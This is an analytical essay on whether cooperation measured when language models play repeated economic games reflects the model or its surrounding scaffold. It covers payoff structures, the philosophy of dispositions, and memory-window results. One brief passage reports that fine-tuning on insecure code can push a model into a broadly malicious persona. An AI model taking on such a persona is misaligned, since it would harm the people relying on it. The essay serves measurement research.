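# Scaffold Sensitivity and the Attribution of Strategic Dispositions to Language Models

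## How a language model becomes a player in a game

A large language model is a program that takes a text and produces a probable continuation of it. In the early 2020s researchers began having these models play the games that economists use to study cooperation between people, and describing the results in terms of character. They might describe one model as cooperative, another as exploiting partners who trust it, and a third as playing close to what game theory prescribes for a selfish player. For instance, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was unusually unforgiving and never cooperated again after its partner defected once.

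A language model cannot play a game unaided. It keeps no record of earlier rounds and can produce only text. Other code has to describe the game, select how much of the past the model sees, and turn the model's words into a legal move. That code, together with its standing prompts, is the scaffold. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call it the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, and define an agentic model as a model plus a harness. The underlying model is one fixed set of weights, the numbers produced by training. A system is an underlying model together with one particular scaffold, and anyone who watches a match is watching a system. The same underlying model can play differently under another scaffold. Scaffold sensitivity is how much a measured behaviour changes when the scaffold changes but the weights, the game and the opponents stay the same.

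### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3 points, and if both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two players who each look after their own score end with 1 point each, although both would have received 3 by cooperating. In a single round, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The numbers vary between studies, but their order stays the same. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of arrangements that sustain cooperation, uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, and *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 4, 3, 1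 and 0.

In the public goods game, several players each decide whether to contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied and then divided equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how recall affects cooperation, uses three players with 1 point each and a multiplier of 1.5. With *k* contributors, a contributor ends the round with 0.5*k* points and a free-rider with 1 + 0.5*k*. A player who stops contributing therefore gains half a point, while the other two each lose half a point. Everyone ends with 1.5 points if all three contribute, but with only 1 if nobody does.

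The donation game is simpler still. Each player can give up *c* points to give the other *b* points, where *b* is larger than *c*. If both give, each gets *b* − *c*, and if neither does, both get nothing. If only one gives, the giver loses *c* and the other player gains *b*. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 2, adding one point to every payoff produces the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues use. The version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 cannot be written as a donation game, because a player who cooperates gives up 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

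### One move, from game state to action

For example, two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma might both cooperate in rounds 1 and 2, and the system under study might then defect in round 3 while its opponent cooperates. At the start of round 4, the program that runs the match has stored three pairs of moves and a score of 11 to 6.

The scaffold first turns the game into text. Akata and colleagues convert the payoff matrix into written rules and call the two options F and J, so that loaded words do not steer the answer. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* calls them Blue and Yellow for the same reason. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), by contrast, names the game and both moves. It warns that the instructions heavily influence play, so it piloted several wordings and kept the one that gave the most consistent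 results. This makes the results steadier, but they do not show how much play varies with the wording.

The memory window is the part of past play that the scaffold shows the model when it chooses a move. With a window of two rounds, the model sees one mutual cooperation and one defection before its fourth move. With a window of one, it sees only the defection, and with a window of zero, it sees only the rules. Liu and colleagues vary the window from 0 to 80 rounds and write each past round as a short line with the moves and the resulting payoff. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) gives an example that includes the last five rounds plus running totals of how often each player has chosen each action and how many points each has collected. The totals summarize the whole match, so "a window of five" means something different there than it does in *The Memory Curse*.

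The model then writes its response, and scaffolds differ widely in how much text they allow before the decision. Akata and colleagues ask for a single token, which is a word or fragment of a word. *Modeling Human Behavior* allows no text besides the choice. Liu and colleagues ask for up to 500 words of reasoning, followed by the action on a new line in a set format. A scaffold may also add a reflection step, an extra model call in which the model reviews past play or criticises a draft decision before the scaffold finalises the action. Some scaffolds may offer a tool instead, passing a question to ordinary software (such as a routine that calculates what each option would have earned against the opponent's moves so far) and adding the answer to the next prompt.

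Last, a parser reads the output and looks for a legal action. It also needs a rule for replies that contain none, such as asking again, discarding the round, or entering a default move. If the default is "defect", every garbled reply lowers the measured cooperation rate, even though the model did not choose that move.

The program records both moves, adds up the points, and repeats the loop for round 5. The model's weights do not change between rounds, so it can learn about its opponent during a match only from the text that the scaffold gives it.

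Some of that text belongs to the game and some to the scaffold, and the two are not always easy to tell apart. Liu and colleagues include in their prompt a 99% chance of another round. That is a rule of the game, since changing the percentage would change the game. The remark in *Modeling Human Behavior* that the history is "for reference only, not a rule to follow" is scaffold. A sentence used by Akata and colleagues is harder to classify. They told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and it then went back to cooperating in round 3. If the sentence describes this particular opponent, it belongs to the game. If an experimenter adds it to every match as a general hint, it looks more like scaffold. Readers cannot tell which it was unless the study says so.

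### The policy as a formula

The Concordia contest, a competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, supplies a compact notation. Entrants built agents for text-based social situations such as haggling over prices or organising a strike. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, write an agent's policy, its rule for acting, as

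π ≡ LLM(*f*(*o*))

Here *o* is the observation, the text the agent receives from the game. The scaffolding function *f* turns that text into another text. LLM stands for one or more calls to the model, each of which returns text sampled from a probability distribution. The organisers gave all 25 teams the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams submitted only their versions of *f*.

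Memory enters the formula through *f*. Strictly speaking, a function of the current observation alone cannot remember anything, so once there is a memory window *f* has to read *h*, the history of observations and actions, in place of *o*. Tools enter through *f* as well: Smith and colleagues list numerical computation among the things a scaffolding function may do, next to persistent memory, logical constraints and the preprocessing of observations. A reflection step adds a second call and nests the formula:

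*y*₁ = LLM(*f*₁(*h*)), then *y*₂ = LLM(*f*₂(*h*, *y*₁))

The first output, *y*₁, is a draft, and *f*₂ puts it in a prompt requesting criticism. The second output, *y*₂, is still text, so a full description also needs a parser, *g*, which the notation leaves out and which turns that text into the move, *g*(*y*₂).

The formula puts almost no limit on *f*. An entrant could write a scaffold that replaces the observation with an instruction to answer "cooperate". With almost any competent model inside it, the system would then cooperate in nearly every round. At the other extreme, *f* passes the observation on unchanged. Real scaffolds lie somewhere between these extremes, and readers cannot tell where from a record of the moves.

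### Three measures from one match

Suppose the match from above runs for six rounds, and that the opponent is a short script that always cooperates. (C stands for cooperate, D for defect.)

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's move | C | C | D | C | D | C | |
| Opponent's move | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| System's points | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
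| Opponent's points | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which the player takes the game's cooperative action. Here it is 4 out of 6, or 67%. In self-play, where every player is a copy of the same system, the rate usually pools the decisions of all the copies.

Exploitation of a cooperative opponent is the share of rounds in which the system defects against a player that keeps cooperating. Here it is 2 out of 6, or 33%. The system earned 4 points more than it would have under steady mutual cooperation, and the opponent earned 6 fewer. Scripted opponents are useful for this measure because we know whether they are cooperative. Akata and colleagues used one script that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that defects once and then always cooperates.

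Distance from equilibrium play can be measured as the points per round each player could have gained by changing only its own strategy. The system earned 22 points against this script but would have earned 30 by defecting in all six rounds, so its gap is 8 points, or 1.33 per round. If the opponent had defected in every round against the same six moves by the system, it would have earned 22 points instead of 12, so its gap is 1.67 per round. Play is at equilibrium only when both gaps are zero. If the system had defected in all six rounds, its own gap would be zero, but play would still not be at equilibrium because the script could have earned more by defecting too.

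The system's three figures all come from the same count of four Cs and two Ds. Against a constant cooperator, the exploitation rate is one minus the cooperation rate, and the system's gap is two points times the cooperation rate. A study that used only this opponent and reported that a model was less cooperative, more exploitative and closer to a best reply would be reporting one finding three times. Against other opponents, the measures can vary separately. Tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the opponent's previous move, never exploits a constant cooperator, but against a constant defector it cooperates in only one round of six (17%).

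Repetition further complicates the equilibrium measure because it changes what counts as equilibrium. If the players know that the match lasts exactly ten rounds, as in the experiments of Akata and colleagues, the equilibrium in the standard analysis is to defect in every round. If instead another round follows with probability δ, two players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after any defection. Continued cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − δ) points in expectation, and defecting now is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more. Liu and colleagues use a continuation probability of 99% and payoffs that give the same threshold, so unbroken mutual cooperation can be equilibrium play in their game. In the ten-round game, it is as far from equilibrium as possible. The gap calculated above holds the other side's moves fixed, which is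 correct for a script that never reacts but wrong for an opponent that retaliates.

### From the record to the model

A claim about a model's strategic disposition, its tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of games, opponents and conditions, usually rests on three statements:

1. In these matches, this system cooperated.
2. So this system tends to cooperate.
3. So the underlying model tends to cooperate.

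The first statement is an observation. The second generalises from it, and can fail if there are too few matches, only one game, or opponents that are all alike. For example, six rounds against a constant cooperator contain no information about retaliation. More matches and more varied opponents can fix this. The third statement goes from a claim about a whole to a claim about one of its parts. More matches under the same scaffold do not help with that step, because they only give a more precise estimate of π, which is the model and *f* together.

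Scaffold sensitivity casts doubt on the inference from the second statement to the third. The second statement can still be true, because changing the scaffold creates a different system and the original one still plays as it did.

Psychologists say a score has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, treats validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of a score. The same 67% can therefore be a valid measure of how the system plays but not of what the model tends to do. Lin also draws on a causal condition from measurement theory, that the attribute must exist in the thing being tested and that changes in the attribute must produce changes in the score. It is unclear whether the third statement meets either part of this condition. A model may have no general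 tendency to cooperate, only a collection of responses to particular kinds of prompt. And if the cooperation rate changes with the memory window while the weights stay the same, then a difference in scores between two models that different teams tested under different scaffolds may not come from the models at all.

The name given to a behavior can mislead even when the scaffold stays the same. Liu and colleagues also ran a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each claim between 2 and 5 points and the player with the lower claim earns a bonus at the other's expense. The researchers count only a claim of 5 as cooperation. In one condition (a window of five rounds, no written reasoning), Meta's Llama-4-Scout had a cooperation rate of 0.0% and earned an average of 4.00 points a round. With no claims of 5, that average is possible only if both copies of the model claimed 4 practically every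 time. In the selfish equilibrium, each player would earn 2. Whether this pair was uncooperative depends on the definition, and a reader who saw only the rate would probably misunderstand how the pair played.

Researchers have to test case by case how fragile such scores are. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that an earlier study had attributed to GPT models. But when Akata and colleagues reordered the options, relabelled them and swapped points for dollars or coins, GPT-4 remained as unforgiving as before. This is decent evidence that its unforgiving play was not an artefact of wording. The checks did not test the rest of the scaffold, because they did not change the memory or the number of model calls.

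Not every shift under a new scaffold counts against a disposition, because a tendency can be conditional. A player disposed to return cooperation for cooperation has no record of cooperation to respond to when its memory window is zero, and it may then defect as steadily as a player with no such disposition. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow a distinction from cognitive science that applies here, between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on one occasion under particular constraints. A low cooperation rate without memory is good evidence about performance under that constraint, but rather weak evidence about what the same weights would do if given the record of the match.

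## Deciding whether the claim is about the model or the system

The sentence "this model is cooperative" can express at least four claims, and different evidence would refute each of them:

- The system claim: this system cooperates.
- The average claim: this model cooperates on average over a universe of scaffolds, the set of scaffolds that the claim covers.
- The every-scaffold claim: this model cooperates under each scaffold in that universe.
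- The profile claim: this model cooperates under certain stated scaffolds and not under others.

The table below gives invented cooperation rates for four models playing the same game against the same opponents. Each model is run in four scaffolds, with or without a ten-round memory window and with or without a reflection step. Suppose that these four scaffolds make up the whole universe, that a player "cooperates" if its rate is at least 60%, and that the profile in question is "cooperates with a memory window but not without one".

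| Model | Neither | Reflection only | Memory only | Memory and reflection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 90% | 85% | 25% | 70% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 85% | 25% | 35% |

All four models score 85% with the memory-only scaffold, so the system claim holds for each of them there, and a study that used only that scaffold would find no difference between them. The average claim holds for A and C, the every-scaffold claim only for A, and the profile claim only for B. Only the system claim holds for D.

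To refute the system claim, a critic has to run more matches with the same system and find a rate below 60%. D's 25% rate with reflection added does not refute it, because adding reflection makes a different system.

The average claim allows exceptions, such as C's 25%, and is false only if the mean over the universe is too low, so it depends on how much weight each scaffold gets. If three quarters of the scaffolds in use had a memory window, B's average would be 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 15 = 67.5%, and B would count as cooperative on average even though none of its scores had changed.

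A single counterexample refutes the claim that a model shows a strategic disposition under every scaffold, and researchers can prove the claim only if it covers few enough scaffolds to test them all. They have to specify which scaffolds the claim covers before they see the scores, because otherwise a defender could dismiss a counterexample by deciding afterwards that the claim didn't cover that scaffold.

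The profile claim fails if the model defects where the profile predicts cooperation, or the reverse. Here too, the prediction must come before the results. The profile "cooperates with memory unless there is a reflection step" fits all four numbers in D's row because it was derived from them, so the fit does not support it. The profile has to be tested on new scaffolds, such as one with a window of fifty rounds.

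### Masks, finks and mimickers

A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out a standard starting point, the simple conditional analysis, which says that an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

The analysis has well-known counterexamples. Suppose a device makes a dead wire live whenever it senses that a conductor is about to touch it. The wire would conduct if touched, but while it is dead it has no disposition to conduct. Philosophers call this device a fink. A reversed fink makes a live wire dead when a conductor is about to touch it. Packing material around a glass is a mask, because the packed glass would not break if struck, yet it seems as fragile as before. A mimicker produces the response without the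 disposition. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck near someone who hates styrofoam, recognizes the distinctive sound and tears the dish apart.

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis proposed repairing the analysis by adding that the object must have some intrinsic property which, if the object kept it for long enough, would join with the stimulus to cause the response. This handles finks, which work by adding or removing the property, but Schlosser points out in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* that it does not handle masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break.

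In a language model, the weights correspond to the intrinsic property. A scaffold that does not change the weights cannot be a fink, but it can mask or mimic a disposition. If a model writes "I will cooperate" in the wrong format and the parser enters "defect" by default, the parser masks the model's choice. If the scaffold ignores the reply and always enters "cooperate", it mimics a disposition that the model may not have. A memory window of zero does neither. A model that would return cooperation cannot see the other player's past moves, so its disposition is not triggered, more like the fragility of a glass that nobody has struck.

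It is harder to decide whether a reflection step belongs to the model or the system. Suppose model C drafts "cooperate", reviews the draft in an extra call and changes it to "defect". The packing material that keeps a glass from breaking is not part of the glass, but the same weights produce both C's draft and its reversal. Philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can interfere with the object's own dispositions in this way. Sungho Choi argues that it cannot, so on his view C is not disposed to cooperate when it can review its drafts. Randolph Clarke and several others have criticised this position.

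Given its 25%, we can describe C either as a cooperative model whose cooperativeness the reflection step masks, or as a model disposed to cooperate under three of the scaffolds but not the fourth. The first description needs a standard condition in which the tendency would show. For a glass, being unpacked is an obvious candidate, but models have no equivalent. Without one, "it would cooperate if nothing interfered" may mean only "it would cooperate unless it did not", which no score could refute. A workable rule is to speak of masking only where the logs contain the model's final choice and the scaffold then discarded or altered it. C's reversal does not meet that condition, so the second description is better.

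David Manley and Ryan Wasserman replace the single conditional with a proportion. On their account, an object is disposed to do something in a given condition if it would do it in a suitable share of the fully specified cases of that condition. This is close to the average claim, and it allows for degrees, since model C cooperates under three of the four scaffolds and model B under two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is extremely difficult to weigh the cases against each other, or to compare the sizes of infinite sets of them. Scaffolds raise the same difficulty because there is no practical limit to the number of possible prompts. The proportion can be calculated if the cases are limited to a declared finite set, but somebody still has to choose that set.

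The profile claim corresponds to what philosophers call a multi-track disposition, one with several pairs of stimulus and response. For example, an electron's charge accounts for the different forces it undergoes at different distances from another charge. Behaviour that varies with conditions can therefore express one stable property.

### If-then profiles in people

Personality psychologists faced a similar problem from the 1920s onwards. They kept finding that a person's rank on a trait in one situation only weakly predicted the same person's rank in another. The usual remedy was to average behaviour over many situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept that such averages are useful for many purposes, but compare them to climate statistics. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles does little to predict the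 weather on a given day.

Their main evidence comes from a summer camp where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. The observers recorded behaviour in five situations: a peer teased or threatened the child, an adult gave a warning, an adult imposed a time-out, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult offered praise. The researchers then scored each child relative to the group's norm in each situation, which removed the situation's average effect. If the remaining variation had been noise, children's patterns would not have correlated between one sample of occasions and another. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was much more aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. Another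 child was most aggressive when a peer was friendly. The correlations are good evidence that such profiles exist, but they are modest and would support only rough predictions about most children.

The same adjustment is useful for the table of models. Adding memory to the plainest scaffold raises B's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points, from 10% to 85%. The average increase across the four models is 37.5 points, which is the scaffold main effect. The other 37.5 points of B's increase are specific to B and belong to the model-by-scaffold interaction, the part of a scaffold's effect that differs from model to model. This remainder shows what sets B apart, but all 75 points matter to someone who is going to use B.

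Mischel and Shoda also warn against defining situations by labels such as "dining hall" or "woodworking", because a profile based on such labels is of little use in a new place. They looked for features that campers and staff mentioned when describing a child, such as whether the other person was an adult or a peer. Scaffold product names are the same kind of label. Researchers can test "cooperates when the prompt includes the partner's last move" on a new scaffold, but not "cooperates under scaffold X".

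However, stability is not enough to establish a trait. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality inventory to 56 models. They attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale regardless of the item's content, compared with 9–16% in people. They could separate this tendency from real traits because the inventory contains reversed items. An anxious person will agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who tends to agree with any item will agree with both.

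Games need the same precaution. If "cooperate" is always option J, a model that picks J nine times out of ten will have a cooperation rate of 90% under every scaffold that keeps the label. Swapping the labels will reduce that rate to 10%. The every-scaffold claim could therefore hold for such a model for a reason unrelated to cooperation. Akata and colleagues ruled this out for GPT-4 in their games by relabelling the options.

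### The case for evaluating the system

The case for attributing the disposition to the system begins with the fact that only systems act, since stored weights do nothing by themselves. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers reaches a related conclusion about conversation, arguing that people are talking to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory thread rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his three reasons for ruling out the model: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it.

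These reasons concern what could have beliefs and desires, or something like them, so they count for less against a claim about tendencies. A recipe is also abstract and unchanging, but "this recipe makes a dry cake" is a sensible claim about the cakes people bake from it. Whether a coherent description fits a model is an empirical question, and a stable if-then profile would count as a coherent description.

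The fact that only systems act also does not imply that only systems have dispositions. Lewis considers a disc that causes a sensation of yellow in him when the two come together. One can say that the disc is disposed to influence him, that he is disposed to respond to it, or that the pair is disposed to respond when its parts meet. In simple cases the choice does not matter, but it does when someone replaces one of the parts. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, a key loses its disposition to open his front door when the lock changes, although the key itself stays the same. One reply is that the key only ever had the disposition to open locks of a certain type, and still has it. Jennifer McKitrick rejects this reply and argues that some dispositions, such as vulnerability and visibility, do depend on an object's surroundings. The claim that a model "cooperates", with no scaffold specified, resembles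 the claim that the key "opens Shoemaker's front door". Adding the condition "when the scaffold shows the partner's moves" makes it more like "opens locks of this type", and the claim then stays true of the weights whatever scaffold they are used in.

Even within one match, it is not obvious who the player is. Chalmers's thread can pass from one model to another, as long as the later model takes over the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to identify the individual with one model running one conversation, because internal signals from earlier text carry much more information than the transcript does. They calculate that in Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections carrying such signals. On their view, a scaffold that opens a new conversation for each round and pastes in a summary would seem to supply a new player every round. The system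 lasts for the whole match, so it is safer to attribute a cooperation rate to the system.

Another premise, that deployment fixes a scaffold, holds only for one product at one time. A firm that buys a negotiating agent gets one scaffold and needs to know how that agent negotiates, not how the model inside would do elsewhere, so the argument is good for that firm. But the vendor may rewrite the prompts next month. Deployment does not always fix the weights either, because some products switch between a standard and a reasoning model within a single conversation.

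Evaluators can compare models by testing them in many scaffolds, just as plant breeders compare varieties by growing them in many soils, none of which is neutral. Defenders of system evaluation can argue that no scaffold is neutral either, so no setting shows what the weights themselves are like. The lack of a neutral scaffold is a reason to use more than one. It also limits what anyone can claim about a model, because every such claim is relative to the set of scaffolds it is meant to cover.

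A bare API call, a request sent straight to the model through the provider's programming interface, is also a configuration, with a memory window of zero, a single call, no tools, particular sampling settings and some kind of parser. Meyer and colleagues came close to the bare case by presenting every item in a fresh context. They restricted the open models' output to permitted answers, but searched the proprietary models' replies for an answer. Their finding that proprietary models were less biased therefore rests on a comparison of two parsers as well as two groups of models. Bare calls are a useful reference point because they are easy to reproduce, but they are only one column of the table, and in B's case the column with the lowest rate.

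### The case for evaluating the model

The same model may run a customer-service program, a coding tool and a bargaining agent, and nobody can test every combination. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but each of its nine benchmarks covered only two or three scaffolds. People therefore need claims about models, but whether they can make them depends on the size of the model-by-scaffold interaction. B's average of 50% is a poor forecast for every scaffold in the table, since its rates are 10%, 20% and 85%. Hardy and colleagues found a similar problem with task success, where the reliability of rankings was at least 0.935 for systems but as low as 0.148 for models. The best defence of claims about models is to replace the average, where the interaction is large, with a profile that gives the model's rate under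 each scaffold.

A further premise is that developers train and release weights. A developer that publishes its weights can't control the scaffolds other people build, so its pre-release evaluation has to support conclusions about scaffolds that don't exist yet. If it wants more cooperation across all of them, it has to change the weights. But many developers also sell finished products in which they control both the weights and the scaffold, and changing the scaffold may be cheaper than retraining. If a developer does retrain a model but measures the improvement under only one scaffold, it learns only how the new weights behave under that scaffold.

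Scaffolds also probably change faster than weights. A programmer can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, so a result about a system may soon be out of date. This argument is strongest for published weights, which do not change, but a company that hosts a model can replace the weights behind a product name while a customer's scaffold stays the same. Rapid change also weakens the average claim, because an average over this year's scaffolds may not hold for next year's. Profiles are less affected if they describe scaffolds by their features, since any new scaffold will either show the partner's past moves or not.

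The right claim depends on the decision the result will inform. Hardy and colleagues point out that a good fit between a model and its scaffold is signal to someone choosing a system to deploy, but error to someone ranking models independently of scaffolds. A study with only one scaffold supports only the system claim. With several scaffolds, the profile claim is usually the most useful, because readers can use the rates for each scaffold to calculate an average under any weighting, but can't recover those rates from an average.

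### Boundary cases

If a scaffold computes the tit-for-tat move in code and asks the model only to announce it, the system returns cooperation for cooperation, but this is not evidence that the model is disposed to do so. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, describe a similar problem in a benchmark where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5, while a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records as much credit as correct ones. Fixing the benchmark required both leaving the scaffold's decisions to the models and checking submissions against the true records. After both changes, scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1.

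Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions that the claim is about. Otherwise, researchers should either return those decisions to the model or relabel the score as a system result. The same rule applies when the scaffold controls only some of the decisions. Against a partner that always cooperates, a scaffold that imposes tit-for-tat in nine rounds out of ten guarantees a cooperation rate of at least 90%, whichever model is used. If the scaffold only recommends the tit-for-tat move, the model chooses whether to follow the advice, but that choice is informative only if models sometimes choose differently. In an intermediate version of the benchmark, models could retry or skip after a fault but never skipped in 120 episodes, so the experiment could not measure the effect of that decision. Running the scaffold with a trivial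 script in place of the model is an easy way to find out how much of the play the scaffold produces by itself.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning a model generates before it answers. Hardy and colleagues follow their dataset in treating GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models. If a model is one fixed set of weights, these are one model in two configurations, and the setting belongs to the scaffold. For example, if cooperation is 80% at low effort and 30% at high effort, counting two models presents the 50-point gap as a difference between a cooperative model and an uncooperative one. A profile of one model's cooperation at each effort level is more informative because it attributes the gap to a setting the user can change. But if a provider sends high-effort requests to different weights, there are two models.

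The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, is by definition part of the scaffold, but it can change the player's whole character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a view on which later training and system prompts both shape a persona, whose behaviour the model then predicts. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against dismissing such characters as the user's projections. If dispositions belong to characters, a prompt that begins "you are a ruthless trader" replaces the player, and the defections that follow belong to the trader. Beckmann and Butlin note that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also push it into a broadly malicious persona. Unlike a system prompt, however, fine-tuning changes the weights and so creates a new underlying model.

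Prompts that push for exploitation cause the most trouble for the every-scaffold claim, because a single prompt ordering the model to defect would refute it for any obedient model. Excluding these prompts makes the claim easier to satisfy, but then it doesn't cover whether the model will exploit people on request, which a safety evaluator will want to know. It is better to make two claims, one about prompts that leave the choice of move to the model and another about prompts that push for exploitation.

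Finally, developers may train a model inside the scaffold later used to test it, so that the weights adapt to its prompts and memory format. Hardy and colleagues observe that current usage often counts post-training methods as part of the scaffold. On that usage, changing the scaffold could mean changing the weights, and scaffold sensitivity would be impossible to measure. It is clearer to define the model as the weights at the time of the test, including the effects of any training, and the scaffold as the code that runs around them. Researchers can then test the model in an unfamiliar scaffold. If cooperation collapses there, the model has a narrow profile. To compare two such models fairly, researchers can test both in each model's home scaffold and in one that neither was trained in.

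The distinction between a claim about the model and a claim about the system disappears only if the weights keep changing during the match. The scaffold is then a true fink, because playing the game changes the property the disposition depends on. Without fixed weights, there is no single underlying model to make a claim about, so the claim can only be about the system.

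## How much memory changes measured cooperation

An experimenter can vary the memory window by changing one number in the scaffold, leaving the weights, the rules and the rest of the prompt alone, but few researchers have varied it far. Liu and colleagues note that most earlier studies of language models in repeated games ran for ten rounds or fewer. In a ten-round match, even a model with the complete record can look back on at most nine rounds. *The Memory Curse* covers windows of up to 80 rounds, which allows a fairly direct estimate of how much a cooperation rate depends on the memory window.

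### Windows from 0 to 80 rounds

Seven open-weight models played four games against copies of themselves. The models come from Google (Gemma), OpenAI (GPT-OSS), Meta (Llama), Mistral and Alibaba (Qwen), and none of them is among the strongest models of 2026. Three of the games were the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. The fourth was a trust game, in which both players get 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Players who defect against a cooperator get 20 points in one role but only 6 in the other, which is less than the 10 points they would get by cooperating.

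Each model played each game with memory windows of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. Every condition had three runs of up to 500 rounds, each with a different random seed. The prompt instructed the model to write out its reasoning and maximise its total long-run payoff, so it did not encourage short-term gains.

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation fell as the window of visible rounds grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other 10. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its decisions in the prisoner's dilemma with two rounds visible, but in only 20.6% with eighty. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51.2% to 9.5% in the trust game. Between two and eighty visible rounds, the 18 declines range from 3 to 85 percentage points, with a median of about 39.

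The decline can also be abrupt. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 84.9% of the time with three rounds visible, but only 36.2% with five. Two research teams could each choose one of these windows without much thought and reach quite different conclusions about how cooperative the model is.

When memory is very short, extending it raises cooperation instead of lowering it. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 2.9% of the time in the public goods game with no memory and 100% with one round visible. A player without memory may defect even if it has the same preferences as a player with memory. Cooperation therefore usually rises steeply as memory increases from zero, peaks somewhere between one and five rounds, and then falls.

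Of the ten combinations counted as stable, nine stayed at 95% cooperation or above whenever two or more rounds were visible. The exception was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the trust game, which dipped to 90.2% with ten rounds visible. One of the nine, Llama-4-Scout in the traveler's dilemma, cooperated only 0.4% of the time with one round visible. The count also excludes the condition with no rounds visible, where only Llama-3.3-70B in the traveler's dilemma stayed above 95%.

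Cooperation rates often differed substantially across the three runs of a condition. With 40 rounds visible, GPT-OSS-120B had an average cooperation rate of 34.2% in the traveler's dilemma, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points. These numbers would result from one run with almost full cooperation and two with almost none, so the average describes none of the runs. A small standard deviation is also weak evidence that an average is reliable. For GPT-OSS-20B in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, the main results give an average of 5.2% with a standard deviation of 0.4, but another table in the same appendix gives 21.2% with a standard deviation of 22.3 for what appears to be the same condition.

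### Whether the order of the models changes

If showing models more past rounds lowered every model's cooperation by the same amount, a study that used only one window length could still rank the models correctly. The appendix to *The Memory Curse* has data to check whether the drop is uniform. The table gives cooperation rates with two rounds visible and with eighty.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
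|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% → 100% | 74.0% → 53.0% | 70.3% → 35.3% | 51.2% → 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% → 20.6% | 43.5% → 5.2% | 42.0% → 2.7% | 28.7% → 3.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75.4% → 4.0% | 92.8% → 12.6% | 92.7% → 7.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% → 100% | 99.8% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 50.8% → 6.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 100% → 100% | 82.6% → 45.8% | 99.2% → 100% | 45.0% → 2.2% |
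| Mistral-7B | 96.9% → 85.3% | 74.9% → 50.3% | 25.2% → 16.6% | 37.8% → 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 88.9% → 8.0% | 98.0% → 98.3% |

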